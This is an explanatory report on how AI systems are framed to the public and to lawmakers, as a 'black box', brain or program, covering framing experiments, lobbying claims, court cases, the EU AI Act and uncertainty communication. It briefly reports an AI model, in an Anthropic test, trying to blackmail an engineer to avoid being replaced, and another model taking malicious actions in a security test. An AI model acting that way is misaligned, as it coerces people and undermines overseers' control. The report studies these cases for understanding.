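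The term "black box" is only partly accurate, because researchers can inspect and change a model's internals even though they lack an explanation of how it works. Ruthenis defended the term in 2023 by comparing a model to an encrypted computation for which researchers have no key. That comparison now looks weak, because researchers have found "France" inside a model, replaced it with "China" and got "Beijing" as the answer, which nobody could do with an encrypted computation without the key. For most of what a model does, though, researchers still can't make this kind of targeted change.

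A person who pictures a brain will correctly expect an AI system's abilities to come from learning and not to be written down in any one place. Since July 2026 there has also been evidence that one part of the system's organisation may be similar to the brain's. But of the four words, "brain" is the worst guide to what experts know, because it doesn't convey that researchers can read and change every number in the system, or that a company decided what to train it on.

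## Experiments on how AI is described

Cheng and colleagues found that people who compare AI to a brain tend to trust it more, but their survey could not show cause and effect. In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant a description of AI, so a reliable difference in the answers must come from the description.

### Companion, tool or machine

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, ran two such experiments. For the first, in November 2024, they recruited 489 American adults who did not work in computer science and said they knew at most the basics of AI. They excluded those who rushed or failed an attention check, and analysed the answers of the remaining 470. Each person watched one of three videos about large language models, or no video. The videos lasted less than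 five minutes and shared a narrator, a similar opening and a passage on how models learn from huge amounts of text.

The machine video explained how a model predicts words. The model uses the text so far to give every word in its vocabulary a probability, picks one of the most probable words and repeats the process. The tool video covered common uses and gave tips on writing requests. The companion video described language models as "social and intelligent beings" that can show empathy, and compared talking to one to talking to a close friend.

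Participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion video raised ratings. Its viewers gave an average of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The averages were 5.00 and 4.47 for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, and 2.15 and 1.62 for capacities the researchers called emotional, which included intentions, beliefs and free will. Ratings of bodily capacities barely differed.

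This is partly unsurprising because the video said outright that language models understand people and show compassion. Its script mentioned five of the 40 capacities. The difference remained when the researchers left those five out, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what the narrator told them. However, they answered straight after watching, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

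The machine video is more relevant to anyone hoping to correct the public's picture of AI with a short explanation. Compared with no video, it did not reliably change how much of a mind people saw in a language model. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, but ratings of cognitive capacities had plenty. People who watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47), although the two groups' ratings were about the same on average.

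The companion group saw more of a mind in AI but trusted the output of language models less than the tool group did (4.31 against 4.77). The machine group felt more positive about language models than people who had seen no video (4.98 against 4.48). This second result doesn't show how people react to opacity, because the machine video never mentioned that developers cannot explain what a trained model has learned. The video ended with a statement that knowing how these systems work is important, and viewers could easily have concluded that someone already understands them.

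In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found the same effect on a shorter list of ten capacities. They also asked people eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. According to one answer, it was possible to dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but diving there was also completely banned.

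People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. They agreed with it 85% of the time when it was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. In the machine group, the figure for contradictory answers was 57%. This suggests that explaining the mechanism can make people a little more alert to a visible fault. It would not help much with an answer that is false but coherent, and participants in general were no better at resisting Theta when it was wrong.

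### Human-like wording with the same facts

The companion video differed from the other two in its claims as well as its wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to change only the wording. Between January and May 2026 they collected 900 responses from people in the United States and kept the 815 that passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages adapted from published articles, and then answered similar questions.

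The articles were about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Hou and colleagues wrote a human-like and a neutral version of each. Recommendation systems were "smart engines" in the human-like version and "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use in the neutral one. They asked participants who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

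Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording made no substantial difference to the answers. Their Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, favoured the hypothesis that such wording has little or no immediate effect.

A null result could also mean that the questions were too crude to detect a change. To check this, the researchers gave another group three articles about the dangers of AI, including a passage that compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. The 97 people in this group changed their views substantially and began to describe AI in more human-like terms, so answers could change within a single session. But a warning of catastrophe is a much stronger intervention than a change from "behave in ways" to "exhibit patterns", so the check does not rule out small effects, or effects that build up over years of reading the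 news.

The experiment by Hou and colleagues included a message about opacity but was not designed to test its effect. The human-like text on language models said that "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", and the neutral text said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". All 337 people in these two groups therefore read that the technology is opaque, so comparing the groups cannot show whether the message mattered. Comparing these people with those who read about recommendation systems would not isolate its effect either, because those articles differed in almost everything else.

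### "Digital neurons" and "weighted networks"

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the brain analogy. The study showed 954 people eight pairs of invented AI systems, such as two driverless vehicles or two apps for legal advice. In each pair, one description used human-like language and the other did not, and the study randomly assigned the descriptions to the products. Participants chose the product they would trust more, chose the one they thought would give better output, or made both choices in turn.

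If the language made no difference, people would choose the human-like descriptions half the time. They did so in 2,544 of the 4,985 choices about personal trust, or 51%, which is within the range of chance.

The researchers used four kinds of human-like language, one of them biological. Judy, a program to help juries, was described as having either a "brain" whose "digital neurons" digest old trial records or a CPU whose algorithms process them. "Neural networks" in one version became "weighted networks" in the other. The published counts for this kind of language add up to 601 choices of the brain-like version out of 1,243 (48%), so the brain words evidently gave these products no advantage.

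The effect of human-like descriptions seems to depend more on what a product does than on which human quality the description gives it. Verbs of thinking, such as "understands" and "remembers", seemed to have a stronger effect in the first round, when participants chose the descriptions that used them in 56.5% of the choices about personal trust. That preference disappeared in the second round, when the researchers moved these verbs to different products. The original products, which included a restaurant guide and a personal finance app, still did better with human-like descriptions, although these now used verbs of action such as "collects" and "chooses".

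Inie and colleagues' study provides little evidence of what people believe or want from government. Participants had to pick one of two products even if they disliked both, and several said they chose the one that could do less damage. The neutral versions also do not represent the programmed-software model. Few people know what a "weighted network" is, and the phrase does not suggest that anybody wrote its rules.

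### "Algorithm", "computer program" and "AI"

The name given to a system can change what people assume about it when they know nothing else about it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten terms and asked what they associated with it. People found "computer programs" more familiar, more controllable and less human-like than "artificial intelligence". They also considered artificial intelligence more complex, meaning harder to understand, than computers or automated systems.

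Some of these effects were large. The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the technology seemed, 14% in how controllable and how human-like it seemed, and 11% in how complex it seemed. A journalist who writes "program" instead of "AI" may lead readers to assume more human control.

The names also affected how capable the technology seemed in general, accounting for 18% of the variation. People saw more potential in artificial intelligence, computers and computer programs than in decision support systems or sophisticated statistical models. But when participants judged whether the technology would do better or worse than a human at 13 specific tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, their judgments of "artificial intelligence" did not differ reliably from those of any other term. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with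 a human may have hidden the differences, because every term then just meant "not a person".

In a second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. A human manager, or a system under one of six names, either assigned him machinery to check or judged his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Overall, people thought the decision was fairer when an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" made it than when "artificial intelligence" did. They also trusted an "algorithm", a "sophisticated statistical model" and a "robot" more than "artificial intelligence". Answers to a longer set of questions about the justice of the procedure showed no difference between the names.

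No name was best for both tasks. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six for judging Chris's calls and the worst for assigning his work. For assigning work, people trusted "artificial intelligence" less than a human manager, but trust in a "computer program" did not clearly differ from trust in the manager. Changing one noun in a poll about workplace AI could therefore change the answers, and the direction of the change would be hard to predict.

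Unlike Langer and colleagues, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asked about policy, though in very general terms. It surveyed 2,000 Americans, and the results appeared in 2019. According to *General attitudes toward AI*, the survey asked random groups whether AI, robots, or both are technologies that "require careful management". About 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the differences between the three versions were too small to distinguish from chance.

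In another part of the survey, GovAI randomly gave the same respondents the term "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and asked which of ten applications used it. The term affected the answers for every application except social robots. So a word can change which machines people think of without changing whether they want somebody to manage them carefully. However, few people would object to careful management of any powerful technology. Agreement was so high that a different word could hardly have increased it, and respondents did not have to choose between policies or accept any drawbacks.

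### Metaphors and policy preferences

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change policy preferences is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city and asked what the city should do. Two versions of the report gave the same statistics, but one called crime a wild beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting it. Stronger enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, was suggested by 74% of those who read about a beast and 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest tended to favor looking for causes and reforming schools or welfare. Very few thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

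Gerard Steen, W. Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-up experiments for *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version of the report with no metaphor, which the original study had lacked, and in two of the experiments they also asked participants about their preferences before showing them the report. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, but it made no difference whether the report described crime as a beast or a virus.

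Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies, so the old answer options no longer divided people in the same way. They tested the options again, revised their materials and found an effect of the metaphor. Their objection is reasonable, but an effect that appears with some answer options and not others is too unreliable for predicting votes or laws. So a metaphor can sometimes shift policy preferences, but probably by less than the first study suggested.

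The mechanism proposed for crime also requires a metaphor that suggests a remedy. People hunt a beast and treat a virus, but it is less clear what a government should do about a brain, which someone might want to teach, study or leave alone. "Program" is more specific, because people know that programmers can correct a program. If either word affects support for regulation, "program" might have the larger effect, because a simple order to fix the fault could seem sufficient, though no crime experiment can confirm this.

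### Irrelevant neuroscience in explanations

The brain analogy could also mislead people by making a poor explanation sound like a good one. Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested this for explanations of human behaviour in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They wrote good explanations of findings in psychology, and bad ones that mostly just restated the finding. Half of each kind also mentioned a brain area or brain scan, which added nothing to the logic.

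Members of the public and students taking a neuroscience course found the bad explanations more satisfying when they included the neuroscience, but experts did not. The samples were small (81 members of the public, 22 students and 48 experts), but the main result has held up fairly well. In *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (2024), Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin combined 60 experiments and found a modest but reliable effect that varied a good deal between studies. The effect was stronger for text than for brain images, and stronger when people judged how satisfying an explanation was than when they had to decide something, such as the verdict in a mock trial.

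People may be attracted to details from any more basic science, not to the brain in particular. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found in *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (2016) that such details, even when irrelevant, made explanations more satisfying in other fields too, for instance when they added chemistry to biology. If so, a remark about matrix multiplication might make a weak explanation of a chatbot as satisfying as a remark about neurons would.

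Applying these findings to AI is an inference. The experiments used explanations of people, who have brains, and it is unclear whether "its neural network has learned to associate these ideas" has the same appeal when the subject is a machine. Such words brought no benefit to the products in Inie and colleagues' study, although those descriptions were sales pitches rather than explanations. The risk is still worth testing, because a listener learns almost nothing from a sentence like that about why a model gave a particular answer, yet could come away feeling that somebody knows.

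### Interpretability against accuracy

People say they want AI systems that somebody can explain, but many would give this up for greater accuracy. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found both in seven studies with 2,475 participants in total, reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Participants valued interpretability across a wide range of uses, whether the system made the decision or only advised a human, and whether it was more or less accurate. They valued it most when the stakes were high or when the system was distributing something scarce.

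When participants had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they put accuracy first, most clearly when the stakes were high and resources scarce. Those same conditions also made them value interpretability. The two preferences can coexist, since a patient may badly want to know why a system recommended an operation and still prefer the system that is right more often.

Campaigners who want to tell the public that AI is a black box may find that people agree opacity is bad and still accept an opaque system if they believe it works better. The trade-off in these studies was simpler than the one governments face. Participants took the stated accuracy as given, but nobody can measure how a new and very capable model will behave in every situation that matters. One reason to want an explanation is to find out whether a system will stay accurate outside its tests, so someone who has already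 been promised accuracy has less need of one.

### Testing the brain analogy and opacity on support for regulation

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varied a brain analogy and measured support for regulation. It also found none that told a randomly chosen group that developers cannot explain their systems and then asked what governments should do. Ruthenis's 2023 prediction that people would worry much more if they knew this is therefore still untested.

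One experiment could give all participants the same short account of a chatbot that deceived a user. One group would read that the system is like a brain, another that it is a computer program, and a third that its developers trained it on examples. A fourth group would get no comparison. Half of each group would also read that the developers can see every number in the system but cannot fully explain what it has learned. This design would separate the effect of the comparison from the effect of the claim about what experts know, because a phrase such as "grown, not built" combines the two.

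Afterwards, researchers should first test readers' understanding by asking whether they think somebody wrote the deceptive behaviour into the system, whether an engineer could find the cause by looking, and whether research could ever make an explanation possible. Without these questions, a change in support for regulation could come from alarm alone, and nobody would know whether readers' mental models had changed.

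The policy questions should name specific measures that have drawbacks, such as compulsory testing that delays new products, public money for interpretability research, or a ban on opaque systems in certain decisions. This is better than asking about "regulation" because a description of AI could raise support for one measure and lower it for another. A person who learns that no one can explain a model might want more research into it, or might decide that research is hopeless and ask for a ban. Including a group that reads a frank warning of catastrophe, like the one in Hou and colleagues' study, would show whether the questions can detect a change. A second survey a month later would show whether the change lasts.

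The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 60% of people support compulsory testing after one text and 65% after another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of people needed for each text is roughly

7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

where 7.84 is a constant that follows from the 80% and the 5%. Four comparisons would need nearly 5,900 people. Chen and colleagues had about 117 people in each group of their first experiment. That was enough for the fairly large shifts in belief they were looking for, but with groups of that size a difference in policy support would have to be about 18 percentage points to be equally easy to detect.

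## Claims about opacity in testimony, court rulings and law

No experiment has shown how people's policy views change when they learn that AI is opaque, but companies, journalists and judges have made claims about opacity for years. Some of these claims reached governments in writing. For example, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told American and British politicians that the black box problem had been solved.

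### "Solved" in Washington, "resolved" in London

At the end of October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that planned government guidelines for testing AI models. Andreessen Horowitz responded with a letter of protest. Press Herald names Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify among the people who signed it. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen signed too, according to *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*

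The letter acknowledged that supporters of AI safety guidelines often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and so ensured the integrity of open-source models. It didn't name the advancements.

Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim to the US Senate on December 6, 2023, at a forum on AI risk hosted by Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues. In his written statement, *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (Casado, 2023), he made the claim slightly more strongly, writing that recent advances "have now solved this problem". The firm also sent the "resolved" version to a House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models.

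Much of the British text was the American text with the country changed. Casado told the Senate that America's place as a "technological beacon" was a matter of national security. *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* describes the UK as the beacon instead. The claim about black boxes seems to be another sentence that Andreessen Horowitz reused.

The sentence still mattered because the firm's argument about security depended on it. Casado compared open-source software to peer review, since anyone can read the code, so many people look for flaws and find them quickly. He thought this made "overbearing regulations unnecessary". The argument works for ordinary software but not for a language model's weights, which people can read without understanding. IBM's *What is black box AI?* points out that even open-source models are black boxes for this reason. Casado's comparison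 would therefore hold only if somebody had solved this problem, as he claimed.

Like many of the people in the Searchlight survey, Casado was applying what is true of conventional software to something that works differently. He has a doctorate in computer science, so ignorance of computers can hardly explain the mistake.

He could have made the weaker, true claim that publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study it. Independent groups used DeepSeek-R1's published weights to find out where its censorship came from. This supports allowing open models, but it doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

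Interpretability researchers rejected the claim outright. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Nearly two years later, he was one of the many co-authors of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose title contradicts the claim that the problem had been "resolved". The most prominent advance of autumn 2023 was probably an Anthropic paper that extracted readable features from a one-layer toy language model. It was a real result, but nobody could have used it to explain the models the executive order addressed.

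Casado later admitted, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the claim was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Yudkowsky and Soares report both admissions in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* and add that, to the best of their knowledge, neither the firm nor any signatory had contacted either government to correct the record. They oppose the firm and could have missed a private correction, but the copy of Casado's statement on Schumer's website still has the original sentence.

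It is hard to find any effect on policy. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, the Lords committee recommended making market competition an explicit aim of AI policy. The firm would have liked that, but the committee also asked for "a nuanced approach" to open and closed models and an urgent review of the security implications, so it did not accept that openness had settled the question of security. The senators could also ask people who had warned publicly about advanced AI. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, also lists statements from two of them, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

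### How much the companies don't know

In June 2025, Axios' widely read column *Behind the Curtain* called it an "indisputable truth" that companies building large language models "don't know exactly why or how they work".

The word "exactly" makes this much more defensible than the often-repeated "we have no idea". The column also explains that a language model, unlike Microsoft Word, learns from data, and that its engineers know what process they started but not why the model gave a particular answer. All of this is right, and it would better inform a reader who believed that programmers write a chatbot's rules.

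The column is less accurate about particular failures. It ends by saying that AI systems make things up and threaten people, and that "no one knows why". By then researchers could partly explain the made-up facts. In March 2025 Anthropic had published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found a mechanism that makes the model decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names that switch this mechanism off. When a name seemed familiar but the model knew little about the person, it could answer anyway and invent the details. This explains some errors in one model and is far from a full account.

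The threats came from a test in which Claude, given fictional emails, tried to blackmail an engineer. Axios wrote that Anthropic "doesn't know why its machine went rogue and malicious". Anthropic couldn't trace the decision through the network, but it knew a good deal about the circumstances because its testers had designed them, deliberately leaving the model little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

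The column also says that language models are neural networks, "like a brain". The comparison adds nothing to the argument, because Axios attributes the opacity to the huge number of variables behind each choice of word.

The broad wording comes partly from the companies. The column quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in an April 2025 essay that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Elsewhere in the essay, he more precisely described "vast matrices of billions of numbers" that somehow perform important cognitive tasks, and said that exactly how they do so isn't obvious. A journalist with room for one sentence will naturally pick the shorter statement, which leaves out everything that developers do understand.

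Andreessen Horowitz's overstatement was worse than Axios's because it got the main fact wrong. A senator who believed the firm would have seen no need for interpretability research. Axios's overstatement would leave a reader too pessimistic about the details but right about the main fact.

The column's political point was that Washington was doing nothing about a technology nobody understood. The House of Representatives had just voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed that provision 99 to 1 a few weeks later. The provision's opponents talked mostly about children's safety, artists' rights and the powers of the states, so the vote is poor evidence that opacity worried anyone.

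### An inventor with artificial neurons

The brain analogy came up in an Australian court case over a patent application. Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, had applied for patents in several countries on inventions that he said a system called DABUS ("Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience") had made without him. The Australian application, for a food container and ways of attracting attention, named DABUS as the inventor. The patent office rejected it because the rules require the name of an inventor and, in the office's view, a machine couldn't be one.

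In July 2021 Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court overturned that decision in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents*, writing, "We are both created and create. Why cannot our own creations also create?" He compared the units of an artificial neural network with neurons and described DABUS as autonomous.

His legal reasoning was drier than that. He gave three main reasons for allowing an AI system to be an inventor:

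- "Inventor" is an agent noun, like "computer" or "dishwasher", and such nouns can refer to a person or a thing.
- For many inventions that would otherwise qualify for a patent, nobody could sensibly call a human the inventor.
- Nothing in the Patents Act rules out an inventor that isn't human.

Beach did not suggest that DABUS could hold the patent, because it could not own anything. He thought Thaler could, because Thaler owned and controlled the system and had obtained the invention from it. He sent the application back to the patent office for reconsideration.

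The arguments about dishwashers and the wording of the Act have nothing to do with brains. Only the second reason depends on what AI systems can do, and even that reason did not need the comparison with neurons. A judge could say that a program had varied the strengths of its own connections and selected the promising results, then decide whether that amounts to inventing. Using the word "neurons" makes it easier to answer yes, but it adds no evidence about how much Thaler contributed.

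In April 2022 five judges of the Full Court unanimously reversed the decision. They held that under the Act the right to a patent must come, directly or indirectly, from a human inventor, so an application that names only a machine cannot succeed. They did not need to decide whether DABUS resembled a brain. They said the debate about AI had obscured the "prosaic question" of what the Act and its regulations meant. In November the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

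Courts elsewhere reached the same result by similar reasoning. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit relied on the word "individual" in American patent law, and the UK Supreme Court relied on the wording of the Patents Act 1977. Both courts could accept Thaler's description of his machine for the sake of argument and still rule against him.

The claim of autonomy, more than the talk of neurons, did have a practical effect. The case went ahead on the basis that DABUS had invented the container by itself, so nobody examined the most ordinary explanation, that Thaler was the inventor. The Full Court noted this, and pointed out that he owned the program's copyright and the computer it ran on, and paid to keep it running. Those facts might have mattered if somebody had raised the question.

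### Metaphors that come with rules attached

DABUS is an unusual case, but lawyers regularly have to compare new technologies with old ones because the existing rules are about the old ones. In the literature review *AI Is Like…* (2023), AI law scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and noted what each tends to suggest to policymakers. He argues that an analogy can influence a law at several stages, from how engineers design a technology to how judges apply old statutes to it.

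Some of the 55 analogies point to specific concerns. A regulator who pictures AI as software will think about bugs. Picturing it as a black box raises concerns about explanation, accountability and loss of human control, though Maas warns that this picture can also hide the human decisions behind a system. For the brain analogy, he lists concepts borrowed from neuroscience and a risk of attributing human traits to AI. Neither is a policy, which may be why the brain analogy often appears in explanations but rarely in operative clauses.

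The analogy used for an autonomous weapon system can affect which legal rules apply to it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof examined several analogies in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), including weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war. A state that treats such a system as a weapon must review whether it is lawful before using it. Treating it as a combatant raises the question of who is responsible for its decisions. Crootof concluded that no comparison fits well enough to supply the law, and that each can make lawmakers overlook what is new about these systems.

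Copyright cases have tested the idea that AI is a store of existing material, which is much more common among the public than the comparison with a brain. In January 2023 three artists sued Stability AI and other companies over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model that their complaint called "a 21st-century collage tool". If that were literally true, the model would contain pieces of their pictures, and copying would be easy to prove.

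Judge William Orrick did not accept the metaphor as fact. In October 2023 he dismissed most of the artists' claims but let them submit revised ones, and told them to explain whether they meant that the program contained compressed copies of their work and how it used them. The following August he let the main copyright claims go ahead. He mentioned, among other things, a boast by Stability's former chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. This boast helped the artists more than their own metaphor had, because a court could treat it as the developer's admission about how the model worked.

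Two later rulings suggest that even a detailed technical account doesn't settle the legal question. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because the model did not store or reproduce the works it had learned from. A week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, because users could retrieve them with simple requests. Both courts had to say what is in a model's weights, the part that experts find hardest to describe. However, they considered different models, laws and evidence of memorisation, and both rulings were open to appeal.

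### Human-like words in definitions

Legislators have also used comparisons with humans to define AI. The American defence authorisation act for 2019 lists five kinds of system that count as artificial intelligence. One is a system "designed to think or act like a human, including cognitive architectures and neural networks". In 2024 the White House's budget office adopted the same definition for its rules on how federal agencies use AI.

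Read literally, this is a bad description of a neural network, because a network that predicts the weather is not designed to think or act like a human. The mistake probably makes no difference, because a system needs to meet only one of the five descriptions, and another covers anything that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". Nearly every neural network would still qualify without the human comparison.

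The budget office added a more useful distinction by excluding systems whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules". The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes almost the same distinction. Under its recitals, or introductory notes, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Act uses words such as "learning" and "reasoning", but its test is whether a system infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree, meaning some independence from human involvement, far less than Thaler claimed for DABUS.

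Both definitions therefore exclude software that only follows rules written by programmers. Someone who believes that engineers wrote every rule in ChatGPT is describing a product that neither definition would cover.

### What the EU AI Act requires because of opacity

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it gave opacity as a reason for regulating. The draft referred to opacity that may make some systems "incomprehensible to or too complex for natural persons". The final version refers more mildly to "concerns related to opacity and complexity of certain AI systems". Neither passage compares AI to a brain.

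Here the description did lead to specific duties, most of them for systems the Act calls high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or assess credit applicants. Under Article 13, a developer must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it properly. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, understand what it can and cannot do, and override it. These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

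Suppose an employer uses a neural network to rank job applicants. To comply with Article 13, the developer might report how often the system errs, which groups it does worse on and what sort of CV it was never tested on. The employer could use this information, but it wouldn't explain how the network turned an applicant's CV into a score. Article 13 does not clearly require anyone to know how the network did that.

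Under Article 86, the rejected applicant has a separate right to have the employer explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The employer might say that the system's score decided who got an interview and that the employer gave most weight to experience. This explains the organisation's decision, and the employer could give it without examining how the network works inside. The explanation could also be wrong about the network, if the score in fact depended on something else.

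Lawmakers mostly responded to technical opacity with measures that address other kinds of ignorance. Instructions help an employer who has never studied the system, and compulsory documentation counters a company's secrecy. Neither makes a trained network easier to explain. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because demanding a complete explanation would in practice ban most neural networks from these uses, which Parliament and the member states did not choose to do. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act also relies on testing, including attempts to make the model misbehave.

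One passage still reflects the older picture of software. Developers of general-purpose models have to document the number of parameters, which for a language model means roughly the number of weights, and describe what the model is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". An engineer could explain the relevance of each factor in a twelve-factor credit formula in an afternoon, but nobody can do the same for a model with billions of weights. The words "as applicable" presumably exempt developers from having to try.

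## Experiments on communicating uncertainty

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to say how accurate they are, and any such figure is uncertain. Suppose a company wants to tell the public whether its new model can break into a business's computer network without human help. It could write any of these sentences:

- The model broke into 40% of the simulated networks we tried (range between 30% and 50%).
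- The model broke into 40% of the simulated networks we tried, but this figure is uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.
- Some experts think the model can break into business networks, and others think it can't.
- Nobody has tested whether the model can break into business networks.

These statements describe different situations, though people may call all of them "uncertainty". The range and the verbal hedge both qualify a measurement, but only the range shows how far off it might be. The sentence about experts reports opinions and doesn't indicate whether anyone has tested the model. If nobody has, there is no measurement to qualify, and it is a mistake to conclude that the model can't do the task.

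A standard formula produces the range. If the model succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts, the 95% range is roughly

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.40 ± 0.10

This formula accounts only for chance variation in a limited number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions in 12% of runs in the AI Security Institute's test, which gives a range of about 9% to 15%. But under more explicit instructions the rate was 0.4%, far outside that range.

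### Ranges and hedges

The best evidence on ranges and hedges comes from experiments with official statistics. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave the number of unemployed people as 1,484,000. One group read only this figure, another also read "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third also read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

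Both the range and the hedge made people see the numbers as more uncertain, but only the hedge reliably lowered trust in the numbers. Average trust was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the hedge. Across the four online experiments, the hedge lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers typically differ) and the range lowered it by 0.15. The hedge also slightly reduced trust in the people who produced the number, while the range had no clear effect on trust in them.

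Readers had some reason to judge the hedge more harshly, because "somewhat higher or lower" could mean a few thousand people or half a million. But they paid little attention to the size of the uncertainty even when the text gave it. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", but these changes made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. This is a problem for claims about AI, because a success rate between 30% and 50% may call for quite different precautions from one between 5% and 75%.

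Adding the word "estimated" to a figure did not make it seem more uncertain. In the third experiment, giving a range without the central figure lowered trust, but printing the range next to the central figure did not significantly lower it. The fourth experiment used figures on migration to the UK, a topic on which opinion is more divided. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less overall, but stating the uncertainty affected them much as it affected everyone else.

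On the BBC website, 1,531 readers of a real news story saw the unemployment rate reported as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers noticed the uncertainty when given the range, but they did not trust the figure less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) later tested ranges for COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people and found that a range might slightly lower trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

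People can react to uncertainty in opposite ways even when the average effect is near zero. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies of health risks in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

### What readers think "likely" means

The company could also say that its model is "likely" to succeed against a real network. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives probability words like this fixed meanings in its reports. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means a probability of 66–100% and "very likely" means 90–100%.

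David Budescu and colleagues studied how people interpreted the panel's words for probability. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people's interpretations often did not match the official table. Different people gave the same word very different numbers, the meanings of neighbouring words overlapped, and some people put the words in the wrong order. Giving people the table helped only slightly. People also tended to read words for high probabilities as too low and words for low probabilities as too high.

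If this holds for AI, many readers will think a disaster that a developer calls "very unlikely" is more probable than the developer meant. *Verbal probabilities* notes that people also interpret such words differently depending on how severe or memorable the consequences are, so the subject of AI disasters could add to the confusion. If the developer has a numerical estimate, putting it next to the words would help.

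### When scientists disagree

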